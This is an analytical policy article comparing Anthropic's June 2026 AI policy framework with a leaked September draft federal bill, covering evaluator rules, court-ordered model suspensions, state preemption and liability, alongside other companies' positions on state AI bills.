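One claim is that companies accept duties to disclose information but resist outside checks on release. The history of the bills gives this some support. California and New York both dropped audit requirements and kept disclosure requirements. In 2024 Anthropic likewise asked that SB 1047 require published plans and allow less enforcement before harm occurs. In 2026 OpenAI accepted the Illinois law but not the Massachusetts evaluation requirements.

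These five bills are a poor test of whether companies resist having to get approval before releasing a model, because none of them would have required it. The strongest check was in SB 1047, which would have let the attorney general ask a court to intervene before any harm occurred. In its blueprint, OpenAI explicitly refuses to let CAISI block releases, which is better evidence of resistance than its stand on any of the five bills.

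Several cases also don't fit this pattern. TechNet opposed SB 53, which was almost entirely about disclosure, and OpenAI tried to persuade California to rely on other governments' rules. In the other direction, OpenAI and Anthropic supported outside audits in Illinois, Anthropic supported outside evaluations in Massachusetts, and Musk supported SB 1047.

In 2026 OpenAI accepted state checks on whether a developer had followed its own plan, but it wanted the federal government to judge whether the developer's models are safe. SB 315 was also fairly easy for OpenAI to support, because California and New York had already imposed most of its duties and the audit was the main addition.

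Anthropic's stands depend less on which government is in charge. It objected to parts of the audit system in 2024, supported a disclosure law in 2025, and supported audits and then independent evaluations in 2026. It asked the states for stricter rules each year after SB 1047, roughly as Amodei had said it might.

The FRONTIER Act, the House bill from July, may soon provide a clearer test of OpenAI's preference for federal control. Under the bill, licensed outsiders would continually assess the largest developers, which is at least as intrusive as an evaluation every 120 days. If OpenAI supports that provision, its objection in Massachusetts was probably about who should be in charge, but if it asks Congress for a yearly compliance audit instead, it was objecting to the evaluations.

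## What changed when Anthropic's framework was turned into draft legislation?

Anthropic's support for the Illinois and Massachusetts bills matches the policy framework it published in June 2026. By the end of September it had also turned the framework into a draft federal bill, parts of which would surprise anyone who had read only the framework. Anthropic presented both documents as ways to prevent catastrophes, so its vocabulary alone would not have revealed the change.

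Politico published the 37-page draft on October 16. Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, noted that the word "Anthropic" does not appear in it. Every page is marked "Privileged & Confidential" and gives September 29 as the date of the last edit. The findings section is empty, the title is undecided, and the penalty amounts are blank or in brackets. Rijo therefore treated the draft as unverified, but Anthropic had already confirmed that it was circulating the text. A spokesperson told Politico that the bill "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

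### The June framework

Anthropic's framework would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The computing threshold is a tenth of the one in California's SB 53. Developers would test for four kinds of risk: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

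Developers would publish a safety framework, a report on each significantly more capable model, and an overall risk report at least every six months. They would also report serious incidents within 15 days, which suggests that Anthropic had accepted the 72-hour deadline in the Illinois bill only because it wanted the rest of that bill.

Each developer would have to engage an independent evaluator within six months of the law's enactment. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, have access to the developer's most capable models, and publish a review stating whether it disagreed with the developer's conclusions.

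Anthropic was least definite about enforcement. It wanted "a way to block or deter" the deployment of models that pose significant catastrophic risks, and offered lawmakers a set of options. In the main one, an agency could act in four situations:

- The developer had not completed or published the required reports and evaluations.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
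- The developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards in place.

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on deploying further models or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. To prevent abuse, lawmakers could make the agency go to court, confine it to those four grounds, and give developers a fast way to challenge its decisions.

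Reporters made Anthropic's proposal sound firmer than it was. The Next Web's headline, *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, left out "or deter". A law that only fined developers would deter some releases without blocking any, and Anthropic could have called it consistent with the framework.

### The draft compared with the framework

In the table, "narrower" means the draft gives governments or the public less than the framework would have. "Choice" means the draft settles a point the framework left open.

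| Clause | Framework, June | Draft, September | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds for coverage | 10^25 operations, plus $500 million in revenue or $1 billion in spending | 10^25 operations, with a $500 million revenue test | Faithful on the shared figures |
| How often evaluators report | "Regularly" | Every 180 days | Choice |
| Evaluators' qualifications | Government standards and perhaps licensing | Registration and self-certification | Narrower |
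| Who pays evaluators | Pooled or government money suggested | The developer may pay | Choice |
| Urgent warnings | No deadline for evaluators | Evaluators tell the Commerce Department about an imminent risk within 72 hours | Stronger |
| Grounds for blocking | Any of the four above | An imminent risk of mass harm | Narrower |
| Who orders a block | An agency or a court | A federal court in Washington | Choice |
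| State law | Overridden only by a strong federal law, for specific functions | Overridden on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports, and on suspending models | Narrower |
| Liability | No safe harbour | State common law still applies, according to Anthropic | Apparently faithful |
| Updating the rules | Yearly agency review, with possible rulemaking | Commerce cannot set standards for evaluators or for safe models | Narrower |

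The spokesperson's description of the bill was only partly accurate. The options the framework left open don't explain all the differences, because four of the ten changes made the bill narrower than the framework.

### Who could be an evaluator

Under the draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and certify their own fitness. The framework would also have had evaluators certify their independence, but in June Anthropic made that certification a condition of qualifying or getting a license, and wanted the government to develop standards for evaluators. Hashim (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft contains neither standards nor licensing, although the FRONTIER Act, the House bill from July, requires licensed assessors.

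Developers could pay their evaluators as long as the payment "is not contingent on the evaluations' results", as Bot Mutiny quotes the text. That rules out paying for a favorable result. But suppose one evaluator charges $5 million and wants three months with a model, while another charges $1 million and wants a week. Neither fee depends on the findings, and a developer in a hurry will hire the second. That evaluator also knows it could lose next year's contract if its report is harsh.

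When the draft leaked, Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point" (quoted in Hashim). Anthropic had raised the same problem in June, calling it "evaluator shopping", and had suggested that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random. The framework required neither remedy, but both were available to Anthropic's lawyers when they wrote the bill.

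The 72-hour warning is a new requirement. Under the framework, evaluators would publish their reviews and an agency would read them, with no special procedure for emergencies. Under the draft, an evaluator that found the virus model from the earlier example and judged the risk imminent would have to give the warning rather than wait for its next scheduled report.

### When the government could block a model

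Commerce would have to ask a federal court in Washington to suspend the virus model, which the court could do for an initial 45 days. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) reported that the court could act only against an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

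The draft's numbers match those in the framework, in which Anthropic recommended defining catastrophic risk as California does in SB 53. But California uses the definition to determine which dangers a developer must plan for, while the draft uses it to determine when the government may intervene. A developer might therefore have no duty under SB 53 to plan for an accident that would kill 40 people and do little other damage. If a model were about to cause such an accident, the draft would give Commerce no power to prevent it by halting the model.

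Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the threshold as an existing standard that does not affect companies' liability or the government's other powers, though he also said it was probably time to re-evaluate it. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), whose newsletter had praised OpenAI's June blueprint, replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that such thresholds had always been a compromise between industry and people worried about AI, and that the balance of power between the two sides had since shifted.

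The word "imminent" probably matters more than the numbers. In June, Anthropic used it to describe emergencies in which an agency might act before a court had ruled, or a court might speed up a case. Under the draft, Commerce must show that a risk is imminent before it can block any model, however dangerous. One judge might decide that the virus model poses an imminent risk as soon as the public can use it, while another might want evidence that somebody is planning an attack. Under the framework's main option, the agency could have sought a remedy once an evaluator found significant risk.

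The draft also drops the procedural grounds for blocking models. If a developer refused to let any evaluator in, the framework would have allowed a ban on its next models until it complied. Under the draft, the developer might pay a penalty, but nobody could block its models for that alone.

The draft is arguably stronger on first releases, though. The framework's fourth ground concerns models "as deployed", and its ban applies to a developer's further models, so it is unclear whether an agency could have stopped the virus model's first release. The draft lets a court halt the release or use of a model. That is also more than OpenAI asked for in its blueprint, which would deny CAISI any power to block.

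#### What Commerce would have to prove

The framework had offered court enforcement as an option, so Anthropic was entitled to require a court order. The standard of proof is harder to find in the framework. Hashim reports that Commerce would have to make a detailed case for why a model was dangerous, separate from any evaluator's findings. The court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator.

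Under the draft, Commerce would need enough experts to prove the danger from scratch, which would strain its small testing center. Anthropic had suggested nearly the reverse in June. One of its safeguards against overreach would have barred the agency from relying on its own assessment of risk, and an evaluator's adverse finding would have been enough to justify action.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objected to another instruction, which requires the court to weigh the harm that an order "would cause to the frontier developer, to users, and to the public" but not the harm of leaving the model available. The omission may matter less than Calvin suggests, since a judge who had just found an imminent risk of 50 deaths would be unlikely to ignore that risk. But the developer's lawyers could still cite the text to support their argument about harm, and Commerce's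 lawyers couldn't.

Cimino replied that halting a model is a substantial power and that courts should apply "a meaningful standard", but that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used". He compared the procedure to the emergency powers in workplace safety and chemical law. Mowshowitz answered that the comparison supports a faster procedure. Under US workplace safety law, the government can get a temporary restraining order without first notifying the employer. He also thought a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo, so the government should be able to take a model down before arguing about it.

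Anthropic had a good reason to fear abuse. Its framework was already public on June 11, when Quartz (2026) covered it. The next day, Commerce issued the export directive that made Anthropic withdraw two models, and the company edited the draft after that. Hashim read the draft as Anthropic protecting itself after "a capricious executive branch" had targeted it.

But a demanding court test may not provide that protection. Cimino said the bill would leave the government's export controls and other national security powers in place. If so, officials who wanted to stop a model could avoid the court by sending another export directive, and they would have more reason to do so the harder it was to win in court. Stanciuc reported that the draft bars any other agency or official from suspending a model, which is hard to reconcile with Cimino's account unless the draft makes an exception for those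 powers.

### State law

In June, Anthropic set two conditions for preemption. Congress would first have to pass a federal law that "meets or exceeds the strongest measures proposed in this framework", and it could then override state law only on specific functions such as testing, evaluator licensing and related reports.

The draft mostly meets the second condition. It would override state rules on safety disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting, including the main parts of the California, New York and Illinois laws, but leave state laws on children, privacy, consumer protection and civil rights in place. It fails the first condition because it lacks evaluator standards and has narrower grounds for blocking, so it falls short of the strongest measures in the framework. By the standard Anthropic set in June, Congress shouldn't override any state law in exchange for this bill.

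The combination would also leave a gap in the oversight of evaluators. A state that thought they were too lenient probably couldn't license them, because evaluation would be a federal matter. Commerce couldn't set standards for them either.

The draft goes further by barring state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on grounds of catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act has no such provision, according to Hashim. Calvin concluded that getting a court order against a frontier model would probably be harder under the draft than under existing law. He has a point about state courts, since a state attorney general could at present at least try to argue that a dangerous model is a public nuisance and ask a judge to halt it. But the draft would give the federal government an additional route, through a Commerce procedure designed for frontier models.

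Cimino conceded more on preemption than on blocking. He called the wording "not precise enough" and said Anthropic would revise it to make clear that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a lab's ability to shut down a model, as California's SB 1047 would have done.

He also said that since 2024 Anthropic had wanted Congress to override state safety laws only with "a very strong federal standard". But in June 2025 Amodei was willing to let a federal law that required only disclosure supersede state laws, and few people would call such a law very strong.

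### Liability and later changes to the rules

The draft seems closest to the framework on liability. Cimino said it "preserves the role of state common law on liability", so the families in the hospital case could still sue the developer for negligence. In June, Anthropic also wanted to protect claims based on state statutes and to prevent compliance with federal rules from creating a presumption in a developer's favor. Cimino's statement covers neither, so a developer might still argue in court that obeying the new law proved it had taken reasonable care.

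The framework would have had an agency review at least once a year which developers are covered. It also suggested letting the agency write rules to keep its guidance current, with safeguards against too much discretion. According to Hashim, the draft would never allow Commerce to set standards for evaluators or define what makes a model safe. If researchers developed a reliable test for loss of control in 2028, evaluators could choose to use it, but Commerce couldn't make them. The states would have lost their authority over evaluations, so only Congress could require the test.

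Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing institute, said a law overriding many state safety laws should at least create "a federal regulatory regime that can evolve in time". Hashim thought the omission was indefensible for a company whose co-founder, Jack Clark, had recently said full recursive self-improvement might arrive in 2027. According to Hashim, Cimino suggested future policy proposals would address some of the issues beyond preemption.

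### How bad was the draft?

The critics compared the draft with different alternatives. Hashim compared it with the FRONTIER Act and found it much weaker overall, though he granted that it had better provisions on company security and ways of handling containment failures and automated AI research. Calvin, in his complaint about court orders, compared it with existing law. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Mowshowitz described the draft as a version of the FRONTIER Act that improved some parts and weakened others. Because of the state laws it would override, he wasn't convinced it was better than no bill at all.

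These judgments are compatible. A bill can improve on current federal law, which gives Commerce no specific procedure for halting a dangerous model, and still be a bad trade for a state that has an audit law or expects to pass a stricter one. Whether Anthropic changed what it was asking for is a separate question, which depends on how the bill compares with Anthropic's own framework.

### Which document states Anthropic's position?

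Anthropic described the draft differently as the criticism grew. On October 16 its spokesperson called the contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". A few days later Cimino called the draft a "translation" of the framework for a small number of congressional offices, and said it didn't include everything Anthropic would ultimately like to see in law. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* reports that on December 7 Amodei said he had not read the document, that it fell short of a formal bill, and that the team had gone beyond its task by writing a complete text. He also called the preemption language too broad, but said Anthropic's regulatory position was unchanged.

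Amodei's account explains some of the differences better than others. A team working quickly could easily write a preemption clause that was too broad, and both he and Cimino disowned the wording. But the blocking clause looks deliberate, because somebody had to decide that the court would owe no deference to an evaluator and would consider the developer's losses. Cimino also defended that approach, though he left room to adjust it.

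Cimino offered another explanation, that some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any AI law that doesn't also constrain regulation. On that view, Anthropic drafted what it thought could pass. That is a respectable reason to circulate a weaker bill, but it doesn't fit the spokesperson's claim that the bill represented the framework. Mowshowitz objected that a company's opening text sets the starting point for negotiations, so Anthropic had started by conceding points it might have won.

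Amodei hadn't read the draft, so it is weak evidence of what he personally wants. It is much better evidence of what Anthropic asked of Congress, because the company's own staff gave the text to congressional offices. Its secrecy arguably makes it more informative, since Anthropic could earn public goodwill by publishing a strict framework but had no such reason to make a confidential draft look strict. But a discussion draft is a starting point for negotiation, and because this one left the penalties blank, it doesn't show how severe Anthropic wanted them to be.

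The draft was also out of date in one respect when it leaked. In September, while the team was still editing it, Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), arguing that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. He wrote that recent events had convinced him that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough. Cimino said these ideas were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether it could turn them into legislation.

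*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, outlines a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies with employee-level access, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and controls on the pace of frontier AI. The June framework had treated automated AI research as a risk to test for and disclose. A legal speed limit is a much stronger request because it would restrict the research itself.

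Amodei also wrote that any federal bill should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). The framework would have let a strong federal law stop states from adding their own tests for catastrophic risk, but a floor would generally let states add them. Amodei said a week later that Anthropic's position hadn't changed. That is hard to accept on preemption, where the company seems to have moved away from both the draft and the framework.

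On liability, he wrote that complying with AI legislation shouldn't protect a company from being sued, a point Cimino's statement had left open. He wanted companies to pay when they fail to take reasonable care, with responsibility divided according to fault. That matches ordinary negligence law but fits poorly with the CLAIM Act, the House draft under which developers could owe damages even if they had been careful.

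The November essay is closer in form to the June framework than to the September draft. Amodei called the essay an early outline, and phrases such as "most areas" leave exceptions that still need to be defined. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a revised version of the bill.
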